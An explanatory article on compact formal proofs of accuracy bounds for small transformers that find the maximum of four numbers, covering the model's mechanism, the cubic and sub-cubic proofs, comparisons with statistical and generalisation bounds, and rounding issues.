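# What a certified accuracy bound on a small transformer does and does not guarantee for safety

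## What does a certified accuracy bound on a small transformer state?

A certified accuracy bound is a mathematical proof that one particular trained neural network answers correctly on at least a stated share of a fixed, finite set of inputs. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware instead of testing for them. Engineers usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on examples and counting the right answers, whereas a certified bound is deduced from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine everything the network computes.

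Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved such bounds for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each one takes four whole numbers and should output the largest. The group used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. They chose a simple task because formal reasoning takes a lot of work, and very few large software projects have ever been fully verified. They wanted to know whether anyone could reason formally about a network's behaviour with less computation than running it on every input.

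### The Max-of-4 model

A transformer works on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. In the Max-of-4 model, they are the 64 whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each input is a sequence of four. For the input 17, 52, 3, 40, the correct output is 52.

The model has one layer and one attention head, the component that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. It has no MLP, the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention in a full-size language model. Each position carries a vector of 32 numbers (the hidden size), and the whole computation fits in four lines:

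$$h^{(0)} = \mathbf{x}E + P$$

$$\alpha = h^{(0)} Q K^T h^{(0)T} / \sqrt{32}$$

$$h^{(1)} = \sigma^*(\alpha)\, h^{(0)} V O + h^{(0)}$$

$$\ell = h^{(1)}_{\text{last}}\, U$$

In the first line, $\mathbf{x}$ records which token is at each position. The matrix $E$ holds a 32-number vector for each of the 64 tokens, and $P$ holds one for each of the four positions, so the sum of a token's vector and a position's vector encodes both the token and its position.

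The second line computes attention scores. Multiplying the last position's vector by $Q$ gives a "query", and multiplying every position's vector by $K$ gives a "key" for each position. Each position's score measures how well its key matches the query. The function $\sigma^*$ then converts the four scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (The formula does this for every position, but the output uses only the last position's result.) The third line transforms each position's vector using $V$ and $O$, takes the weighted average of the results, and adds it to the vector already at the last position.

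The last line multiplies that vector by $U$ to give 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. The model predicts the token with the largest logit. The prediction is correct when the logit of the true maximum is strictly larger than the other 63. The seven matrices together hold 8,320 weights.

Each of the four positions can take 64 values, so there are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible sequences. These form the domain, the set of inputs the theorem covers. To train each model, Gross and colleagues drew 384,000 sequences at random, less than 2.5% of the domain, and made one pass through them in 3,000 steps. Each training run took less than an hour of processor time. The 151 models differ in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so their weights differ too.

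At this size, a computer can run a model on every sequence in the domain, and the share the model answers correctly is its true accuracy. Across the 151 models, true accuracy averages 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. A model therefore gets about 13,400 sequences wrong on average. The standard deviation is larger than the average error rate, and no accuracy can exceed 1, so some models are clearly worse than the rest.

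### The theorem

Gross and colleagues write the statement they want to prove as a template:

$$\bar{s} \ge b, \qquad \text{where } \bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t}))\big]$$

In words, the expected score of the model $\mathcal{M}$ over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is at least $b$. Here $\mathbf{t}$ is an input sequence, $l$ is its label (the right answer), and $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})$ is the model's output. The function $f$ scores the output against the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these scores, with each input weighted according to $\mathcal{D}$.

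For the Max-of-4 model, $f$ is 1 if the prediction equals the largest number in the sequence and 0 otherwise. The distribution is uniform, so every sequence has the same weight, and the average comes down to a count:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\text{number of sequences answered correctly}}{16{,}777{,}216}$$

A proof of the inequality with $b = 0.95$ guarantees that the model is right on at least 15,938,356 sequences and wrong on at most 838,860. The true number of errors may be far smaller, because $b$ is only a lower limit on the true accuracy $\bar{s}$. The inequality by itself does not identify which sequences the model gets wrong.

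This statement does not refer to the training set. A bound of 0.95 applies to the whole domain, over 97% of which was not in the training set, so the model could not reach it by memorising answers alone.

Under a uniform distribution, a model can fail on a small class of inputs with little effect on its accuracy. Only 2,401 of the sequences consist entirely of numbers below 7, so a model that failed on all of them would lose less than 0.02 percentage points. Someone who cared about small numbers would have to choose another $\mathcal{D}$. The template allows that, and lets $f$ be any exactly defined score, but the proved results concern accuracy under uniform weights.

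### The two parts of the proof

A proof of this kind has a computational part, which Gross and colleagues call $C$, and an argument, which they call $Q$.

$C$ is a procedure that takes a model's weights and returns a number. Run on the model in question, it returns the bound: $b = C(\mathcal{M})$. Nothing so far makes that number trustworthy, since a careless procedure could return 0.99 for any network at all. $Q$ supplies what is missing. It is a piece of ordinary mathematics, worked out by people, which shows that the procedure never overstates:

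$$\forall \mathcal{M}',\quad C(\mathcal{M}') \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(t_{\max},\mathcal{M}'(\mathbf{t}))\right]$$

The symbol $\forall \mathcal{M}'$ means "for every model" of this architecture, whatever its weights, and $t_{\max}$ is the largest number in the sequence. The complete proof for one model consists of $Q$ and a trace, which is a step-by-step record of running $C$ on that model's weights. The same argument $Q$ therefore works for all 151 models, and only the trace has to be redone for each one.

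The design of $C$ may rest on a guess about how the network finds the maximum. If the guess is poor, $C$ returns a low number, which is still a valid bound because $Q$ holds for every set of weights, including those the guess does not fit. An error in $Q$, however, could undermine all 151 bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, describes this arrangement as a program that takes the weights and an explanation of them and returns a worst-case bound, so the bound also serves as a score for the explanation.

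At one extreme, the empty proof uses a $C$ that ignores the weights and returns 0. The argument $Q$ takes one line because accuracy cannot be below 0%. The resulting bound is vacuous because it holds for any model, whether perfect or useless.

In the brute-force proof, $C$ runs the model on all 16,777,216 sequences, counts the correct answers and divides. The two sides of the inequality are equal by definition, so the bound is exact, $b = \bar{s}$, and $Q$ is again trivial. Nearly all of the proof's length is therefore in the trace, which Gross and colleagues estimate at about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, or some 140 trillion. They measure a proof's length by the number of operations in $C$, arguing that a model's weights alone take up far more room than any reasonable $Q$.

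Brute force quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer, because each further position multiplies the number of sequences by 64. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly carry out the brute-force proof. They estimate that a proof for twenty numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The work is interesting for its compact proofs, which take far less computation than brute force and still give a bound well above zero. For Max-of-4, a compact proof adds nothing to what brute force has already established about accuracy, but the known accuracy lets the group check how tight each bound is, which they measure by the ratio $b/\bar{s}$.

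### Other ways to vouch for a network

The usual evidence for a model's reliability is its average score on a sample of test questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats this score as an estimate of what we want to know, the average over all possible questions. It recommends reporting a standard error with each score, which gives a 95% confidence interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are inadequate for small benchmarks.

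Confidence intervals computed from random samples can be misleading. If the Max-of-4 model has a true accuracy of 0.9992, it has about an 85% chance of getting all 200 sequences in a random sample right. When that happens, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, even though the model is wrong on thousands of sequences in the domain.

Larger samples fix most of this. Ten thousand random sequences would typically estimate the same model's accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, far closer than any compact proof in the paper comes. The advantage of a certified bound is that it doesn't depend on a sample, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong.

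Generalisation bounds are closer relatives, and the vocabulary invites confusion, since Gross and colleagues apply the term to their own results as well. In the established sense, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) sets out, a generalisation bound is a rigorous guarantee about performance on unseen data that relates it to performance on the training set. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from a simple version. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

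$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

$R(h)$ is the expected error of the model $h$ on new data, and $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on $m$ independent training examples. $\Delta$ is the width of the range in which errors lie. $P(h)$ is a prior probability that must be chosen without looking at the data and is higher for models that have a short description. The probability $1-\delta$ is over the random draw of the training examples, so the inequality fails for a small share of possible draws.

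The Max-of-4 numbers can be put into this formula, although neither group does the calculation. If every possible setting of the 8,320 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, has the same prior probability and $\delta$ is 0.01, then with 384,000 training examples the square-root term is about 0.49. A model with the average training accuracy of 99.92% is therefore right on at least about 51% of the domain, with 99% confidence. That is a respectable result for a calculation that ignores what the weights do, but any other network of the same size with the same training score would get the same figure. A certified bound depends on the particular weights, so two networks with equal training scores can have different certified bounds.

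Gross and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, saying that the earlier work gives statistical guarantees about what a training procedure produces, whereas theirs concerns particular trained models. More recent results have made that distinction less clear. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) derives a bound that applies to a single trained network as it stands, and computes it for image classifiers with up to 600 million weights. For one large model with a validation error of 0.2, the certified upper bound on the true error is 0.3.

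Their theorem still needs an independent random sample and holds only "with probability at least" a stated amount. The same is true of the bound in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other systems' output. The remaining difference is that these bounds are inferred from a sample, while a certified bound on a small transformer is deduced from its weights.

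A generalisation bound works for data that nobody can define, such as photographs or web text, as long as someone can sample it. The Max-of-4 theorem needs an explicit domain, a known weight for each input in it and an exact rule for the right answer. Few tasks that people care about meet these conditions, though finding the largest of four numbers does.

A local robustness certificate is a proof, like the Max-of-4 theorem, but it covers only inputs close to a particular one. A typical certificate proves that a classifier will give a picture the same label if every pixel changes by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, in any combination. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between programs that look for such proofs. One of its benchmarks uses two small image transformers, with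 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and 100 pictures for each. Each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon = 1/255$, one step on the usual brightness scale, and a program has 100 seconds per picture.

A local certificate guarantees a property for every input in a small neighbourhood, whereas an accuracy bound gives no such guarantee for any region. The certificate does not cover the rest of the input space. The two image transformers classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered pictures correctly, and no number of certificates around chosen pictures would reveal that. The Max-of-4 theorem, by contrast, covers the entire domain but allows a share of errors that could be anywhere in it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, describes compact proofs as a search for "efficiently computable global bounds on model performance". Some verification work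 does go beyond single inputs. For example, the contest also includes a network that predicts the remaining life of machine parts, and its output must stay within a set range for whole ranges of inputs.

### The safety motive

A theorem about finding the largest of four numbers concerns safety only indirectly, through the reason for wanting such theorems. Gross and colleagues open their paper by saying that formally verified proofs of performance are one way to ensure that powerful AI systems are safe and reliable, and they cite guaranteed safe AI, a programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that if verification is to keep up with larger models and more varied uses, proofs will have to be compact, apply to specific models and cover behaviour globally. They found that existing methods fell short because the computation the proofs required grew too fast, and the results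 covered either training procedures or the neighbourhoods of single inputs.

This is a reasonable argument for the research, but proving that a model is right on at least a share $b$ of a listed domain is far from proving that it is safe. A bound of 95% allows errors, and in some systems a single error of the wrong kind would be unacceptable. $Q$ is an argument about exact real numbers, while computers round. People will give a deployed system inputs that nobody listed beforehand. The score $f$ counts right answers, and a system could in principle answer correctly throughout the domain and deceive its users elsewhere. The language models that prompt the concern also have millions of times as many weights as this one. But none of this would be worth pursuing if the only informative proof were the brute-force one, so the first question is how to certify 16,777,216 answers without computing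 them all.

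## How is the bound proved without running every input?

A compact proof sorts the 16,777,216 sequences into groups, so that one short calculation covers every sequence in a group. This works only if the sequences in a group share a property that determines the model's answer. To find that property, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the model picks the largest number.

### How the model finds the largest number

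The Max-of-4 model has one layer and no MLP, so its formula multiplies out into three separate parts. The QK circuit, named after the matrices $Q$ and $K$, sets how much attention each token receives. The OV circuit determines what an attended token does to the logits. The direct path carries the last token straight to the output, bypassing attention. Leaving positions aside for the moment, the logits are

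$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\mathrm{OV}[t_i] + \mathrm{D}[t_4]$$

Here $w_i$ is the attention weight on the token $t_i$. $\mathrm{OV}[t_i]$ is a row of 64 numbers, one for each possible answer, and $\mathrm{D}[t_4]$ is a similar row that depends only on the last token. Each of the three parts amounts to a 64-by-64 table, which anyone can compute from the model's weights and inspect.

The QK table has a row for each possible last token and a column for each token that might receive attention. The group examined it with singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of components. Each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and its singular value measures its size. Across the 151 models, the first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the first component accounts for nearly everything in the table. Its column has a number for each possible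 last token, and these are almost all the same (about 1/8), so the last token hardly affects where attention goes. Its row has a number for each token that might receive attention, and these rise steadily with the size of the token.

A token's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the token's value rises by 1. Attention weights are proportional to $e$ raised to the score, so a token gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it.

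In nearly every row of the OV table, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to 50 raises the logit for 50 more than any other. The diagonal entry exceeds the others in its row by about 21.7 on average. This copying fails only for numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers are that small. The entries of the direct path are much smaller, at around 2.5, and the effects of position, in two further tables, are smaller still. Setting the positional part of attention to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

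In the sequence (12, 50, 31, 7), the second-largest number, 31, is 19 lower than 50, so it receives about $3.4^{-19}$ times as much attention as 50, or less than a ten-billionth. The 12 and the 7 receive even less. The logits are therefore almost exactly the OV row for 50 plus the direct path's row for 7. The OV row has a clear peak at 50, and the direct path's row is too small to move it, so the model outputs 50.

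Inputs whose top numbers are close together are harder. In (49, 49, 50, 49), each of the three 49s gets 0.29 times as much attention as the 50, so the 50 gets only 53% of the total. If 49 and 50 are an average pair in the OV table, the right answer's lead shrinks from 21.7 to about 1.5, and the direct path could reverse a lead that small.

The group reached this account by studying one model in detail and then checking summary figures for all 151. The account is not yet a proof, but it guided their choice of calculations for the proof.

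### The cubic proof

In a 2025 podcast interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, the paper's lead author, Gross, said he found the proofs by first setting a budget for the amount of computation. He would decide, for example, that it could grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. Then he looked for the division into cases that captured the most variation within that budget. For a vocabulary of 64, the cube is 262,144, one sixty-fourth of the number of sequences.

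A budget of that size allows cases that depend on three tokens. Gross and his co-authors chose the largest token, the last token and one other, and they call a sequence "pure" if it contains no other distinct tokens. The sequence (12, 50, 31, 7) has four distinct tokens, so it is not pure. Replacing 31 with 12, or 12 with 31, gives the pure sequences (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7). The proof's central claim is that if the model is right on both of these, it must also be right on (12, 50, 31, 7).

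A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Pick any wrong answer $r$. For each token $t$, let $m_t$ be the amount by which $r$ would lead 50 if the model attended to $t$ alone, with the direct path included. Let $a_t$ be $e$ raised to the token's attention score, which is always positive. On the original sequence, the lead of $r$ over 50 is

$$\frac{a_{12}m_{12} + a_{50}m_{50} + a_{31}m_{31} + a_{7}m_{7}}{a_{12} + a_{50} + a_{31} + a_{7}}$$

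The model is right if this is negative for every $r$. The denominator is positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters. For the two pure sequences, the numerators are

$$2a_{12}m_{12} + a_{50}m_{50} + a_{7}m_{7} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2a_{31}m_{31} + a_{50}m_{50} + a_{7}m_{7}$$

The average of these two expressions equals the numerator for the original sequence. If both are negative, so is the numerator, and $r$ loses on that sequence too. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity.

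The proof saves work by reusing each check for many sequences. For example, suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 7, and exactly two of the first three tokens are below 50. There are three positions for the single 50 and 50 choices (0 to 49) for each of the other two tokens, which makes $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ sequences. Only 50 checks are needed, one for each value from 0 to 49, with that value in both of the other positions. If the model passes all 50, it is correct on all 7,500 sequences.

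Suppose the checks fail for 47, 48 and 49. The other 47 values still give $3 \times 47^2 = 6{,}627$ certified sequences. The remaining 873 count as errors, including (12, 50, 49, 7), which the model may well get right. All the sequences that pass their checks form the certified set, and the proof shows that the model answers each of them correctly. The bound is the size of that set divided by 16,777,216.

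The model attends slightly more to some positions than to others. The averaging argument still holds, with weights that differ a little from half and half. But (12, 50, 12, 7) and (12, 12, 50, 7) can now give different results, and checking every order would multiply the work. The group proved that, when positions are ranked by the attention they attract, the worst order always keeps equal tokens next to each other. They therefore test two orders per case, one with the copies of the maximum at the top of the ranking and one with them at the bottom. Testing only the order that gives the 50 the least attention would not be enough, because moving the 50 also changes the last token's share.

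Position also has a small direct effect on the logits. The proof assumes that all the attention falls on the most damaging position. No real sequence behaves like this, but the assumption can only lower the bound.

The combinations of maximum, last token, third token and number of copies make 178,816 cases, about a hundredth of the number of sequences. Each case takes little computation because the program computes the tables once and then looks up the values. To keep the computation small, the program takes the worst wrong answer separately for each token and for the direct path, even if no single wrong answer is the worst for all of them.

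The cubic proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, or 34 million, and on average certifies an accuracy of 95.31%. The baseline is brute force, which uses no understanding of the model. In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, Gross and colleagues describe this baseline as a straight line, because the certified accuracy grows in proportion to the number of inputs checked. Running the model on half of the inputs certifies 50% if it is right on all of them. One run takes at least several thousand operations, so 34 million would cover at most a few thousand sequences, well under 0.1% of the domain. The cubic proof also works for models trained on twenty numbers, for which brute force is infeasible.

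### Assuming the worst about the rest

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They remove the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, or replace them with average or random values, and check whether the network still performs well. Setting the positional part of attention to zero was one such test. These tests provide good evidence, but they only show how the model behaves with the replacement values.

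Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation". They replace some of the model's values with whichever values would do the most harm, rather than with zero or an average as in ordinary ablation. If the model still gives the right answer, this proves that it also does so with its real values, which cannot be worse. For example, the cubic proof handles position by bounding the damage the positional tables could cause, without having to explain what they do.

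How much this loosens the bound depends on how freely the worst case may vary. If the attention weights could take any values, the worst case would give the largest number no weight, and the bound would be 0%. The cubic proof avoids this by using each token's actual attention score, so it considers only weights that the model could produce, or weights very close to them.

### Sub-cubic proofs

With a vocabulary of 64, even the cubic proof takes almost no time. But a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the cube of 50,000 is 125 trillion. The group therefore looked for proofs that never loop over three tokens at once. This ruled out the checks described above, so they had to find substitutes for each that take less computation.

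The proof uses one substitute for all sufficiently small tokens, because it makes little difference which of them appears. In the model studied most closely, the right answer leads by at least 7 about 96% of the time when attention is entirely on the maximum. A typical smaller token could favour some wrong answer by about 43 if it had full attention. Its reduced share of attention lowers this to about 13 when the token is one step below the maximum, which is still enough to matter, but to 1.1 at three steps below and 0.3 at four.

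The sub-cubic proof therefore sets a gap for each combination of maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens. It considers only sequences whose smaller tokens are at least that far below the maximum, and assumes the worst case for which tokens those are. With a maximum of 50, a last token of 7 and a gap of 4, one check replaces the 50 checks of the cubic proof and covers more than 6,000 sequences. Most of the gaps are between 1 and 5. The proof counts a sequence as an error if any smaller token is closer to the maximum than the gap allows, which applies to about 6.9% of all sequences.

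Someone must first search for these gaps, and in its simple form the search takes longer than the brute-force proof, although the group expects it to be easy to speed up. They do not count the search towards the length of the proof, which covers only the gap table and the work of checking it. Gross told Filan that compact proofs are quick to check but not necessarily easy to find. Measuring a proof this way is standard, but the operation counts therefore understate the computation needed to certify a new model.

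The proof also separates two terms that the model adds together. The effect of the direct path depends on the last token, whereas the OV row that matters most depends on the maximum. Adding them for every pair of tokens and every possible answer would take $64^3$ sums. Instead, the proof takes the worst effect that any last token could have through the direct path and adds it to the OV row for each maximum. For (12, 50, 31, 7), this replaces the harmless contribution of 7 with the most harmful contribution of any token.

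Low-rank approximation further reduces the computation. Filling in the QK table requires multiplying four matrices together. A single rank-one matrix, described by only 64 numbers for the row and 64 for the column, accounts for almost all of the table. The proof can use that matrix plus a limit on how large the remainder could be. The same approximation works for the direct path.

Separating terms can waste a great deal, and a method that the group calls the "mean+diff trick" recovers some of the loss. Suppose the right answer's lead is $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ and we want to know how small it can get without looping over all three variables. Let $y$ be either 1 or 2. When $y=1$, $f$ is 9 or 11 depending on $x$, and $g$ is 0. When $y=2$, $f$ is −1 or 1, and $g$ is 10. The lead is never below 9. The obvious shortcut adds the smallest $f$ to the smallest $g$. The trick first moves the average of $f$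 for each $y$ (10 and 0) over to $g$, and leaves only the deviations from the average to be treated separately:

$$\text{separately:}\quad -1 + 0 = -1$$

$$\text{mean+diff:}\quad \min(10+0,\; 0+10) + (-1) = 9$$

The shortcut fails because it combines an $f$ from $y=2$ with a $g$ from $y=1$, which can never occur together. Its result of −1 would count the case as an error, while the trick's result of 9 certifies it. The trick works well here because $f$ depends much more on $y$ than on $x$. Otherwise, its result could be worse than the shortcut's, though still valid. The interpretation shows which parts of the model barely vary, and therefore where the trick is likely to work well.

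### Length against tightness

The group compared 102 proofs: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Each variant combines one of ten ways of limiting the leftover in the QK circuit with one of five ways of handling the direct path, with or without mean+diff. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the 151 models, with operations and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two. "EU" is the paper's name for the direct path.

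| Proof | Certified bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 ± 0.033 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 ± 0.080 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Quadratic QK and EU | 0.283 ± 0.036 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The last column is the group's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that someone would have to read off the model because the proof doesn't explain them. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary list of 64 logits for each of the $2^{24}$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers in total. The cubic proof needs only the tables for the circuits and positions.

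The "quadratic" proof in the last row handles the QK circuit and the direct path without multiplying out their tables. It takes about as many operations as the ordinary sub-cubic proof but gives a far lower accuracy bound, so at this size it is a worse proof. Its advantage would be that the number of operations grows more slowly as the model gets larger. Even that advantage is limited, because Gross and colleagues found no way to shorten the calculation for the OV circuit, which still requires the full table. They connect this with not understanding how the circuit's matrices copy tokens in so few dimensions, although they know that the circuit does copy them.

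Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because each shortcut discards information, and the proof must then assume the worst case for whatever is missing. It replaces the real last token with the most harmful one, and the real third token with the worst of all those beyond the gap. Some loss is unavoidable unless the discarded details make no difference, but its size also depends on how ingenious the proof is. The paper sketches a way to recover some of the sequences lost to the gaps, which the group had not yet programmed. The figures in the table are for these particular proofs, and a better sub-cubic proof may exist.

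Shorter proofs use more understanding but give worse bounds, yet among proofs of the same type and length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The paper identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. The researchers tested the within-group trend on sub-cubic proofs that treat the QK table as a rank-one matrix. The accuracy of this approximation varies across the 151 models and is measured by the ratio of the first singular value to the second.

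The trend was clearest for a proof that limits the leftover by its largest singular value. The fitted line gives a bound of about 54% of true accuracy for a model with a ratio of 500, and about 59% for one with a ratio of 750. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models. The trend is partly built into the method, since a smaller second singular value directly reduces the error the proof must allow for. The result still confirms that the bound responds to the quality of the explanation, which makes it usable as a score.

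### How small errors add up

The drop from 0.702 to 0.283 comes largely from parts of the weights that do almost nothing. The QK table is the product of four matrices. Removing the one or two largest components from each matrix left entries with no visible pattern and a distribution close to a bell curve, which the paper calls structureless noise.

The product of the four leftovers is an error matrix. The largest difference between two entries in the same row is the most that the noise could shift attention from one token to another. In the same units, going up by one number adds about 7 to a token's score. The accompanying table lists the limits that different methods put on this difference for the closely studied model, and converts each limit into steps from one number to the next. Gross and colleagues chose four of these limits, ranging from 1.8 to 97, for their slides to illustrate how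 errors compound.

| Method | Limit on the difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two blocks, then limit the differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Limit the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
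| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The true effect is about a quarter of a step, too small to make the model prefer a smaller number, but the methods that use less compute cannot prove this. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the four leftover matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. The four together would stretch a vector that much only if each matrix's output pointed in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The directions do not line up this way, and the combined matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most 7.6. But showing this requires multiplying the matrices, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

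The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) takes even less computation but performs much worse. A limit of 390 steps is useless for a vocabulary of only 64 numbers, because the noise could outweigh any difference in size.

A limit of 97 still allows some conclusions. It does not rule out that the model prefers a number up to about 14 steps below the maximum, but in roughly 40% of all sequences every smaller number is at least 14 steps below it. This fits the paper's average bound of 31.6% for the variant that uses this method on the QK circuit alone. Another variant, which limits the direct path by its singular values, gives a bound of 0.00000338, or about 57 of 16.8 million sequences, although the models are right on more than 99.9% of all sequences.

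The leftovers in this model do not behave like random errors, which tend to cancel, so an argument that assumed they did would have been wrong. The largest row difference in the trained model is 1.85. When the group replaced the leftovers with random numbers of the same general size, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real leftovers are thus about four standard deviations worse than chance. The group suspects that training allows more error for large numbers, since a large maximum tends to exceed the other numbers by more.

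Gross gave Filan an example of the underlying difficulty. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular to one another, but confirming this for a particular set requires comparing every pair, which is about half a million comparisons for a thousand vectors. He considers such problems the biggest obstacle to larger proofs, though he has found nothing that looks like a fundamental barrier. In the Max-of-4 model, the difficulty arises within a single product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues speculate that in deeper networks there may often be no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, worst-case proofs would become vacuous even for networks that work well. Later projects have tried to reduce the noise or accept weaker guarantees.

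### How to read a low bound

Every row in the table of proofs describes the same 151 models, whose average accuracy is 99.92%, but the certified bound falls from 95.31% to 28.3%. Someone who saw only the 28.3% figure could not tell whether the models were inaccurate or the proof was weak. Here, the low figure is almost entirely due to the proof. Even the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified on average, but the models get only about 13,400 wrong, so they answer at least 98% of the uncertified sequences correctly.

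This matters if anyone uses certified bounds to decide which systems are safe enough to deploy. A high bound is informative even if the proof method is crude, but a low bound is not evidence of danger. With the cubic proof, a typical Max-of-4 model would fail a requirement of 99% certified accuracy even though its true accuracy is at least 99%. Bounds are also unreliable for comparing models, because a network with tidier attention can get a higher bound than a more accurate network with messier weights.

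Showing that a model is inaccurate takes either actual failures or a proof that its accuracy is at most some figure. Most of the group's theorems already give both lower and upper limits, and the group expects upper bounds to be straightforward. Reporting both bounds would make a weak proof easier to recognise. For a typical model here, any valid upper bound must be at least 99.92%, so the quadratic proof would yield a range from about 28% to nearly 100%. A regulator could see from a range that wide that the proof had settled very little about the model.

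## Does the certificate hold for the program that is actually run?

The theorem describes a mathematical function: seven matrices of real numbers, combined by exact arithmetic. What a user runs is a program that does nearly the same calculation on a processor that rounds after almost every step. The bound applies to that program only if several further things are true:

- Rounding changes few of the model's answers and does not inflate the number that $C$ returns.
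- The argument $Q$ contains no mistake, and the code for $C$ carries out the procedure that $Q$ describes.
- The program uses the same weights that $C$ examined.
- The surrounding code passes the four numbers to the model correctly and reports the model's answer.

For a program that handles four whole numbers, ordinary testing can settle the last point. The others need more care.

### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and an exponent that sets the scale. The processor rounds each result to the nearest number of this form. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000004 apart, so logits of 50.000001 and 50 both become 50. If the first is the correct answer's logit, the model is correct in exact arithmetic but produces a tie on the computer, which the theorem counts as an error.

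Rounding can also reverse the order of two logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and a wrong answer's logit is 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the right answer's logit is 1, which is higher. But a processor that adds from left to right starts with 16,777,216 + 1, and because the 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 16,777,217, it rounds the result to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, so the wrong answer has the higher logit. If the processor adds the two large numbers first, it gets the correct sum of 1. The same weights can therefore give different answers depending on the order of addition, which programmers usually leave to a software library.

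Gross and colleagues set out in an appendix what it would take to allow for rounding. Let the subscript $\mathbb{R}$ stand for exact arithmetic and $\mathbb{F}$ for floating point, so that $\bar{s}_{\mathbb{R}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\mathbb{F}}$ are the model's accuracy under each. $Q$ proves that $C_{\mathbb{R}}(\mathcal{M}) \le \bar{s}_{\mathbb{R}}$. The computer, however, ran the floating-point version of $C$, and $b$ is the number it returned. Two more proofs are needed, one for each place where rounding occurs:

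$$\left|C_{\mathbb{R}}(\mathcal{M}) - C_{\mathbb{F}}(\mathcal{M})\right| < \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\bar{s}_{\mathbb{R}} - \bar{s}_{\mathbb{F}}\right| < \varepsilon'$$

The inequalities then form a chain:

$$\bar{s}_{\mathbb{F}} \;>\; \bar{s}_{\mathbb{R}} - \varepsilon' \;\ge\; C_{\mathbb{R}}(\mathcal{M}) - \varepsilon' \;>\; b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$$

If $b$ were 0.9531 and both error terms were 0.001, the running program would be right on at least 95.11% of the domain. The group did not work out either term. They expect that existing methods can supply both, but leave this to future work.

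The terms are separate because $C$ and the model do different calculations. $C$ multiplies the weight matrices together to fill in its tables, while the model passes a vector through the matrices one at a time. The results are identical in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them differ slightly. Some steps of the proof also rely on identities that hold only in exact arithmetic. For example, the cubic proof relies on one expression being exactly the average of two others.

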